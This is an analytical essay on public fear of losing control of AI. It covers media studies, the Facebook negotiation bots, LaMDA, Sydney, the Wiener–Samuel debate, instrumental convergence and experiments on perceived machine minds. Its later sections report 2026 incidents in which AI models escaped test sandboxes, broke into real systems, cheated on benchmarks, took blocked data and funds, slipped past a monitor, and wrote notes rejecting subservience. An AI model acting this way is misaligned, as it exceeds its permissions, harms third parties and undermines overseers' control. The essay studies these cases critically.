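*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how coverage of AI changed over time, starting with more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total. Three paid workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was about AI, rated how optimistic it was on a five-point scale, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of these concerns was that people would lose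 control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet as an example.

Newspaper coverage of AI increased sharply from 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Worry about AI's effect on jobs also rose.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one of its three readers thought it did. When they checked this rule for concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. A constant error rate wouldn't create a rising trend, but with so few mentions the size of the rise is uncertain.

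The association between AI and science fiction in the newspaper peaked in the early 1990s, well before worry about loss of control became common, so the timing doesn't suggest that journalists were simply repeating films. Some later articles reported what scientists themselves were saying. One from 2009 described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired an expert panel on AI's long-term future around that time, so he was studying coverage that his own field had helped to produce.

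Fast and Horvitz also trained software to recognise the worry, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI, and found a similar rise. This makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper, but it can't show whether the press influenced the public or both responded to the same events.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017 researchers at Facebook built chatbots that bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own secret point value for each kind of item, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, *Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). One bot then practised against another and adjusted itself to win more points.

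The bots earned points for the deals they made, not for good English. When the researchers let both bots adjust themselves, the language drifted, and one bot produced lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which probably meant something like "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed and regularly retrained the other on human dialogue.

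In June 2017, Facebook's *Deal or no deal* disclosed that its negotiation bots had drifted away from human language and explained how this was fixed. Alarming reports that Facebook had shut down the AI appeared weeks later, as the timeline in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) shows.

| Date in 2017 | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Facebook | The bots developed their own language when both were learning, so researchers kept one fixed |
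| 14 July | *Co.Design* | Asked whether people should stop AI inventing languages, and reported that Facebook had chosen to require English |
| 29 July | *Inquisitr* | Used the odd dialogue to suggest a parallel with Skynet |
| 30 July to 1 August | *The Independent* and many others | Facebook had shut the bots down after they began talking in their own language |
| 31 July | Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers | Called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" |

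The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted that *The Sun* had asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian broadcaster had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The story was partly true, since Facebook did stop the bots from inventing language. A spokesperson said in eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the researchers had not set out to study that language. The headlines presented a change to an experiment as an emergency and described gibberish as a secret language. They also left out a finding more relevant to control. Some bots pretended to want a worthless item so they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

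A similar panic arose in early 2026 over Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents could post. Some agents' posts called for private channels where people couldn't read their messages, and headlines warned of a robot rebellion. Kahn's article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) argues that the bots' behavior probably had a different cause this time. The Facebook bots had changed their language because it earned them points, whereas the Moltbook agents were no longer learning and were probably writing what a bot on such a site might be expected to write. Batra told Kahn that people "want to see another being". But Kahn also warns that agents with access to real computers could do damage even if they were only imitating plotters.

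### LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, the engineer who called Google's LaMDA sentient, was not frightened of it. He had signed up in autumn 2021 to test whether the chatbot produced hate speech. When he asked it about religion, he noticed that it was talking about its rights, and he pursued the subject. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Mind Matters (2022), the conversation changed his mind about Asimov's third law of robotics, which concerns self-protection.

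Lemoine gave Google transcripts as evidence. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that in one of them the chatbot claimed to be a person and said it feared being switched off. Lemoine told the *Post* that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a young child who happened to know physics. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) adds that Lemoine tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and spoke to members of a congressional committee.

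Google put him on paid leave in early June 2022 for leaking confidential information, and said it had investigated his claim and found no basis for it. He published an interview with LaMDA on 11 June, the day the *Post* broke the story under the headline "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". This headline was more careful than those about the Facebook bots, because it presented the idea as one man's belief. Mind Matters' *When LaMDA “Talked” to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) described signs that somebody had edited the transcript, which made the interview weaker evidence than it looked.

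Almost all AI researchers rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" because LaMDA had learned to predict patterns in human dialogue and could therefore imitate a person without feeling anything. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, thought the episode showed how easily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness.

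Experts also conflated intelligence with sentience. David Pfau of DeepMind predicted that people would one day find it incredible that anyone had thought language models were intelligent. If intelligence means performance, that prediction now looks wrong, but the case against LaMDA's sentience doesn't depend on it.

Among the critics, Emily Bender blamed companies that promoted language models as a route to human-like intelligence. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written that large models might be "slightly conscious". Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, complained in Tech Newsday's *Experts Reject Google Engineer’s Claim That AI Is Sentient* (2022) that talk of sentience took the pressure off big technology companies.

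### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Early users discovered that its hidden instructions called it Sydney. On 14 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours, and described the experience two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*.

Roose began with ordinary questions. He then introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of themselves that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's shadow self might be like. The chatbot replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful, creative and alive. Later it said that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

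The newspaper quoted the conversation accurately and published it in full, but the transcript's headline gave Sydney's statement that it wanted to be alive without the question that had prompted it. Someone who read only the headline could easily have mistaken the statement for a spontaneous confession. Sydney's answer is also a rare case in which a wish to be creative appears beside a wish to be free, although a chatbot asked to describe its hidden desires will naturally produce some.

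Roose knew the model was predicting words and did not believe it was sentient. He worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, which they could do without having any desires.

Microsoft acknowledged that long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and on 17 February it limited them to five questions and replies. Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it had failed to predict, which is a reasonable cause for concern. But it changed that behaviour within days, so it had not lost control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

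### Warnings from inside the industry

Five weeks later, in March 2023, the warnings came from people who worked on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outsmart and replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

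In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The statement didn't mention minds, intelligence or creativity, or explain how extinction might happen.

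The companies kept building more powerful systems, and in 2026 the warnings became more specific. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI that automates AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing it. In September, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AISN #81* (2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that he warned AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

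The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess risks and allow outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. The companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

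### The charge that warnings are advertising

Critics of the AI industry think its warnings about its products don't drive customers away the way a car maker's warning about its own brakes would. They reason that a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling the public that it is powerful.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. His main targets were academics and other critics outside the companies. He argued that they believed companies' boasts about their technology and changed only the predicted result, from wonderful to terrible. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both exaggerate AI and distract the public from existing harms such as surveillance and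 poor working conditions.

People sometimes use alarm about AI to sell things. Kahn reports that a researcher traced the three most widely shared screenshots of Moltbook agents seeking privacy. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large company can afford testers and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can, so it may gain from a rule even if the rule costs it money.

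Either accusation could be true without the other. Bender and Hanna think the companies exaggerate what AI can do, but a company could seek protection from competitors even if its product were as powerful as it claimed. The charge of exaggeration has also become harder to defend since 2021, because AI now proves famous theorems. A warning based on real abilities isn't hype, even if it helps sales, but it may still exaggerate the chance that people will lose control of AI.

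### The reply

Many people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Others, including Hinton and Coxon, have left jobs in the industry. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly urged employees who care about safety to leave the leading companies, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote those companies.

Some executives have also asked for rules that would bind their own firms. The waiting period Amodei proposes would most hinder a company about to use a much stronger model in its own research, and Anthropic might well be that company.

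The reply answers the charge that all such warnings are marketing, but it is more convincing for some people than for others, because an executive's motives can differ from those of an employee who resigns. Musk signed the 2023 letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company. People without a product may still gain attention, donations or influence. A warning can also be right or wrong whether the person making it profits from it or gives up a good salary to make it.

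### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Companies' private conduct is more revealing than their public statements. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. The following month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. A company could consistently favour one rule and oppose another, but a gap between its speeches and its lobbying supports the view that its warnings are insincere. Internal messages with the same estimates of danger as the public warnings would support the view that they are sincere.

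Sacks's accusation is more plausible if a proposed law makes every newcomer buy an expensive licence. Requirements that apply only to the largest developers, and become stricter as their models improve, are a poor way to keep out small competitors. It would also help to know whether a company still supports a rule after it starts to delay the company's own products.

Companies that warn of disaster but keep building AI are not necessarily insincere, though critics often ask why they don't stop. Their executives may believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor, although executives who wanted an excuse to continue would say the same thing.

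In February 2015, ten months before the announcement of OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have been advertising the company's products at that point, although the same fear later helped to justify founding it.

People who call AI companies' warnings marketing also assume that fear helps sell products, but IBM's sales executives once believed the opposite. Their customers were managers buying machines for offices where people were nervous, whereas today's AI companies must also impress investors and recruits, who may be more attracted to a technology that sounds dangerous. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning business customers and investors to read either a company's warning or a plain description of the same product, then comparing how much they would pay for it or invest in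 it.

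## The argument that an inventive machine cannot be controlled

The argument that people will lose control of machines is much older than today's AI companies. One of its oldest versions is that a machine that can come up with things its designer never thought of may also do things its designer can't prevent. This idea isn't central to any of the best-known stories, but mathematicians and engineers have argued about it since the 1950s, starting from a remark that Ada Lovelace published in 1843.

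### Lovelace and Turing

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never finished building it. Lovelace translated an account of it by the Italian engineer Menabrea and added long notes. In her notes to *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

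Lovelace wrote that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. She also thought that preparing mathematics for the engine would show the subject in a new light. Her remark was about where the ideas came from, not about whether people could control the engine.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what to expect. But he thought that people who rule out such surprises wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A person can know all the rules of multiplication without knowing what 7,919 times 6,841 is.

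Surprise is a low standard for originality, since a badly wired machine can also surprise its owner. Turing expected critics to say that the creative act was his own in finding something surprising, and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. A later point in the paper matters more for control. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict some of its behaviour.

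The following year Turing went much further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Once machines could think, he said, they would probably soon overtake people, because they wouldn't die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

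Turing drew a conclusion about machines' power from reasons that concern only their ability. He gave the machines no motive, and he may not have thought they needed one, since the machines in *Erewhon* gain power because people come to depend on them. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but not "astronomically remote", and thought it would arrive within the next thousand years, if at all.

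Most scientists of the time weren't persuaded that machines could be intelligent. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, recalled a cliché from computing conferences that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. Good (1962) added that the computers of the day went wrong very often, but never did anything intelligent as a result.

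### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the cliché that a machine can produce only what people have put into it was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that ordinary people concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to people. He rejected both the belief and the conclusion.

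Wiener's main evidence was a program that played draughts on an IBM computer. A simple draughts program scores each possible move on factors such as the number of pieces it would win or lose, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also looks back over earlier games and changes how much each factor counts, so that its scores better match the moves that led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The programs were still clumsy at finishing off a game, and anybody could switch them off.

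Wiener doubted that an off switch would always be enough, because people may not learn that they should stop a machine until it is too late. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before reaching the brake. He compared people who run fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they get no information from those muscles about the position of their limbs.

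Wiener also worried about the purposes people give to machines. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt with a warehouse of bottles that nobody will buy. A military computer that has learned from war games could win on points while losing the country, if the rules leave out what the country cares about. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes how closely these passages match later discussions of the risks of AI.

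Wiener's argument can be set out like this:

1. A learning machine can find strategies that its designer did not foresee.
2. It can carry them out faster than people can understand them.
3. The purpose that people give it may differ from what they really want.
4. Therefore it may do serious harm before anyone knows to stop it.

Arthur Samuel, IBM's draughts programmer, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his answer. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and it "does not possess a will". Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Together, these statements make the following argument:

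1. Unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules.
3. Therefore it has no will of its own.
4. Therefore it is not a threat to people.

The two men meant different things by "put in". Samuel had given his program the rules of draughts and a method of learning, and its winning play followed from these. In that sense he had put the play in. But he couldn't have predicted the winning moves, and he lost to them. Wiener cared about what the programmer knows, and Samuel about where the machine's behaviour comes from, so each could be right by his own standard.

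Wiener and Samuel disagreed more seriously about what makes a machine dangerous. Wiener's numbered argument doesn't require the machine to have a will, and the bottle factory bankrupts its owner without one. Samuel accepted that machines could be dangerous in the way that cars are, but he treated their lack of a will as a reason not to see them as a threat, which is the weakest step in his argument. He also allowed that a machine might have "subsidiary intentions" derived from those of its programmer, and later writers would argue that the danger lies in these intentions.

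Samuel's reply works better against another passage in Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have ended up directing their masters. He wrote that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. But an enslaved philosopher had his own wishes before he was enslaved, and Wiener gives no evidence in the article that a draughts program has any.

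Wiener had once agreed with Samuel on this point. In a paper from the early 1950s he wrote that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form, not of "an independent will". Samuel (1981) quoted this sentence in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, and said it was still valid. He described Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid", and complained that people with such views blamed the computer for human failings. By then machines had done people a great deal of good and had not taken over, but this was evidence only about the computers of 1981, few of which learned anything or acted without close supervision.

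### A million plans

A small calculation shows how little of a machine's behaviour a designer may foresee. Suppose that a machine can choose among 1,000,000 possible plans, and that it gives each plan a score and carries out the one with the highest. The designer has time to review 100 of them. Suppose also that the review gives no clue about which plan will score best, so that every plan is equally likely to be the winner. The chance that the designer has already seen the winning plan is then:

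100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the machine will carry out a plan that its designer never reviewed. The designer would need to review half a million plans to have an even chance of seeing the one it carries out in advance.

In this example, people cannot foresee which plan the machine will choose, even though it has no will and only compares numbers. An unforeseen plan is not necessarily harmful, and may simply be a better way to run a warehouse.

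The chosen plan is likely to be dangerous only if harmful plans also tend to score well. Suppose that 1,000 of the million plans would do serious harm. If harm is unrelated to the score, the chance that the best plan is harmful is only 0.1%. But suppose the machine gets points for closing customers' complaints, and the 1,000 harmful plans all delete the complaints unread. These plans might well get the 1,000 highest scores, in which case the machine is certain to choose one. The designer has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful plan among the 100 reviewed, and may honestly report that the system looks safe.

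For control to be lost, people must also notice the problem too late to correct it. If the machine deletes one complaint an hour and someone checks every evening, the damage is small, but if it deletes the whole archive in a second and there is no backup, nobody can do much about it. Speed matters for the reason Wiener gave, but so do backups and whether anyone is checking.

The calculation understates how much control designers have, because they don't have to review plans one at a time. A chess programmer can't predict the program's moves but can guarantee that all of them will be legal. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the experts, but all the program could do was place a stone on a Go board. A designer who can put firm limits on every possible plan doesn't need to predict which one the program will choose. Those limits are much harder to state for software that can write and run its own programs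 on a real computer, and they may have holes that nobody knows about.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

Many people who dismiss the fear of AI argue, as Samuel did, that machines have no will. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because they are products of natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers design AI, so he sees no reason for it to share that taste. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019. They wrote that AI never had to struggle for survival, so it has not acquired a survival instinct.

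The best-known people on the other side agree with much of this. In 2012 Bostrom, who imagined the paperclip machine, proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Pinker is reassured that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, while Bostrom worries that it doesn't bring kindness or good sense either.

The main disagreement is about what a machine would do to reach its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would try to break into other computers so that it could play more chess, and it would resist being switched off because that would stop it playing. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same useful steps, such as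 gaining resources and staying in operation. On this account, a machine might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, much as a novelist with no interest in money still needs some to pay the rent.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. He thinks the mistake is to give a machine a fixed goal that it treats as certainly right. He and his colleagues showed mathematically that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

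Suppose a household robot could book a holiday for its owner. It estimates a 60% chance that she would love the trip, worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −20.

- If it books at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the trip and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the idea, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

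The robot does best by leaving the decision to its owner. If it were certain that the trip was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking, and any chance of her refusing by mistake would be a reason not to ask. The case for asking depends on the owner knowing what she wants and on the robot being uncertain about the right things, neither of which is easy to arrange.

Pinker responds to such scenarios by arguing that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request, and that engineers test things before relying on them. LeCun likewise thinks that competent builders would include safeguards in a machine's objectives and add more when they saw it misbehave. Events in 2026 partly tested these predictions, both about machines and about the companies that build them.

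### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were taking a very hard test of their ability to find security weaknesses. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways out, left messages for one another and searched other people's computers for the answers.

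Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, a model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the models were reckless, in that they were willing to do harm to finish the task, and that their reasoning was biased, in that they tended to dismiss or misread signs that the systems were real.

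All three conditions from the worked example are present in these cases. The companies hadn't foreseen what the models would do. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. OpenAI's models got out by combining previously unknown weaknesses, and the company called some of their methods "creative". Inventiveness gave the models a way to escape, but it doesn't explain why they used it.

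Harmful plans also scored well or seemed likely to. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that the models discussed in their messages. When the models couldn't find an honest solution, they kept trying other things. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating but carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring program required more.

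OpenAI was also slow to correct the problem. Someone at the company noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of these findings. The alarm that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, more than a week after the break-in began. The machines' speed was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

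Wiener's argument holds up well in this test. Samuel's premises partly hold up too, because people had set up the rewards that led to the cheating, even though nobody meant to encourage it. But knowing that people were responsible would have done little to reassure Hugging Face.

Anthropic's findings support Pinker and LeCun's main claim. The company found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. In some cases the models had tried to stop the exercise. One gave up its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. Anthropic was judging its own products, however, and has already had to revise its judgement once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their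 own beliefs. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

Pinker's point about stupidity looks weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. Another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models raised the objection themselves and then found a way round it, so neither had misunderstood what people would think.

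Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried the company most. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public library. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

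The evidence partly supports LeCun's confidence in safeguards. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the older model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer ones about 30%. Builders can therefore reduce the behaviour considerably, but they did much of this after the harm, and the safeguards are imperfect. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the program to judge that nothing real was at stake.

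Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that machines would collect generally useful things, and some of OpenAI's agents did. The company says they stopped reasoning about their own test problems and began gathering access, passwords and information that might help the whole group. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, reads other cases from the company, involving a model built to work for long periods, as early forms of instrumental convergence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the model's persistence gave it more chances to do unwanted things, and that the company paused access to it after finding failures that earlier tests had missed.

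The models may have gathered passwords because training had rewarded them for probing the systems around them, not because they had worked out that access is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI also found that they readily adopted one another's goals. Omohundro's theory doesn't explain why some agents read the same messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI's account of the July events also doesn't describe any agent trying to stop people from switching it off, the most alarming behavior he predicted.

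None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because the companies stopped the models and repaired the systems. OpenAI still called what happened in July a "warning shot".

Researchers have also looked for models that act on their own aims. In simulations from the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested models from six companies and distinguished those that carried out a user's harmful request from those that pursued their own motivations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do but not how often they do it.

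A case that OpenAI published in September comes closest to showing a wish for freedom. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that an unreleased model left notes for its future self during training. The notes said it did not answer to companies or governments and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but a reason to investigate.

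The notes closely resemble the instructions that people write to make chatbots ignore their rules, and the model's training data, which included text from the internet, probably contained many of those. So although the notes could be quoted as evidence that intelligence leads to rebellion, the model might have been repeating a familiar kind of text, or it might have learned to write such notes because they helped it score well. Whatever their origin, the notes could be dangerous if a later copy of the model obeyed them. Researchers could test whether it would by running the same tasks with and without the notes and comparing what the model does.

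## Experiments on whether seeing a mind in AI makes people afraid

Arthur Samuel thought a machine without a will was no threat. Psychologists have instead studied whether people fear machines more when they believe the machines have a will or any other sign of a mind. In randomised experiments, they give groups of people different descriptions of a machine and compare how much each group fears it.

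### Robots that can refuse an order

In 2017 Złotowski and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested whether a robot's apparent autonomy affects how well people accept it. They tested this by showing people videos of robots that supposedly could either disregard human commands or only obey them. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security, they recruited 176 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

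People who watched videos of a few robots that could disobey felt more realistic and identity threat from robots in general. They also opposed robotics research more, and Złotowski and colleagues found that both kinds of threat accounted for part of this greater opposition, with realistic threat often accounting for more. Worry about jobs and safety seems to have contributed more to the opposition than the feeling that robots made humans less special. This explanation is less certain than the other findings, because the researchers assigned the videos at random but could not assign the feelings. Someone who already disliked robotics research might have reported feeling threatened to justify that opinion.

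The videos also differed in more than the robots' autonomy. A robot that can disregard commands is already partly out of control, so participants learned about a danger as well as a capacity. A robot could choose its own goals and still stop when told to. The experiment therefore shows that people reasonably object to robots that may disobey, but not that seeing a robot do something clever leads people to conclude that it will disobey.

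### Machines that seem to feel

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Beware Emotional Robots* (2017) describes the "uncanny valley", which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori thought that people like robots more as they look more human, except for a large dip where a close but imperfect likeness makes people uneasy. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, asked whether a machine's mind could cause the same unease without any change in its appearance.

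Researchers showed 92 people a virtual reality scene in which two digital characters, a man and a woman, had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. According to ZME Science, the characters complained about the hot weather, and the woman was annoyed with a friend who was late. Everyone saw the same recording, but the researchers told some participants that people were controlling the characters and others that a computer was. They also told some that the characters were following a script and others that they were acting on their own.

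People who believed they were watching AI that acted for itself found the scene eeriest. The groups did not differ reliably in how human or how attractive they found the characters, so appearance can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that people treat a scripted character's sympathy as a performance by the scriptwriter, whereas unscripted sympathy seems to come from the machine. But all the participants heard the same emotional conversation, so the experiment can't show whether AI that acted for itself would have seemed just as eerie discussing something unemotional, such as train times.

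Pauketat and colleagues cite another experiment that did separate thought from feeling. People found an AI system with both capacities scarier than one with only thought or only feeling. Pauketat and colleagues also describe a later study by Stein and colleagues, in which a complex AI system seemed eerie with or without a humanlike body, while a simple algorithm seemed eerie only with one.

Some abilities unsettle people because they exceed human ones. *Mind-Reading Machines*, by Grundke, Stein and Appel, compared robots that detect people's thoughts with robots that detect their emotions. Grundke reports that in two online experiments, with 335 and 536 people, participants were more averse to the robots that read thoughts, and differences in personality did not change this. She suggests that people are used to others noticing their emotions, whereas no human can read thoughts. Privacy could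 also explain the result, since people would presumably object to a thought-reading device even if it had no mind.

Stein and MacDorman (2024) argue in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that machines might make people uncomfortable by imitating human qualities such as intelligence, creativity, emotion and empathy too closely. The evidence for creativity is weak, because experiments with AI art, music and video have had conflicting results on whether such work makes people feel threatened.

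Eeriness is also different from fear of losing control. A visitor can find a waxwork eerie without expecting it to leave the museum.

### Friend and enemy at once

Other experiments had given contradictory results, with people preferring robots that had more of a mind in some and less of one in others. In *Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021), Dang and Liu argued that people feel both ways at once. A questionnaire that runs from "bad" to "good" can't detect this, because someone who hopes a robot will look after her mother but expects it to take her job might choose the midpoint, and so might someone who never thinks about robots.

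Dang and Liu described robots with high or low mental abilities to American and Chinese participants, and measured separately how far they saw robots as allies and as enemies. Participants were more ambivalent about robots with high mental abilities, and Americans were more ambivalent than Chinese participants. This suggests that crediting a robot with a mind strengthens both positive and negative feelings about it, so researchers who asked only about threats would miss the hope people also feel.

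A German experiment tested whether autonomy has the same effect and found much less of one. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 university students read descriptions of a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. The students did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about the more autonomous robot. They did report feeling more torn about it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added controls. Autonomy may matter less than mental ability, or students may have found it hard to develop mixed feelings about a robot they had only read about.

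Some of the disagreement between studies may also come from differences between people, since a clever robot that repels one person may appeal to another. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) investigated this possibility in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*.

### Four experiments with Corion

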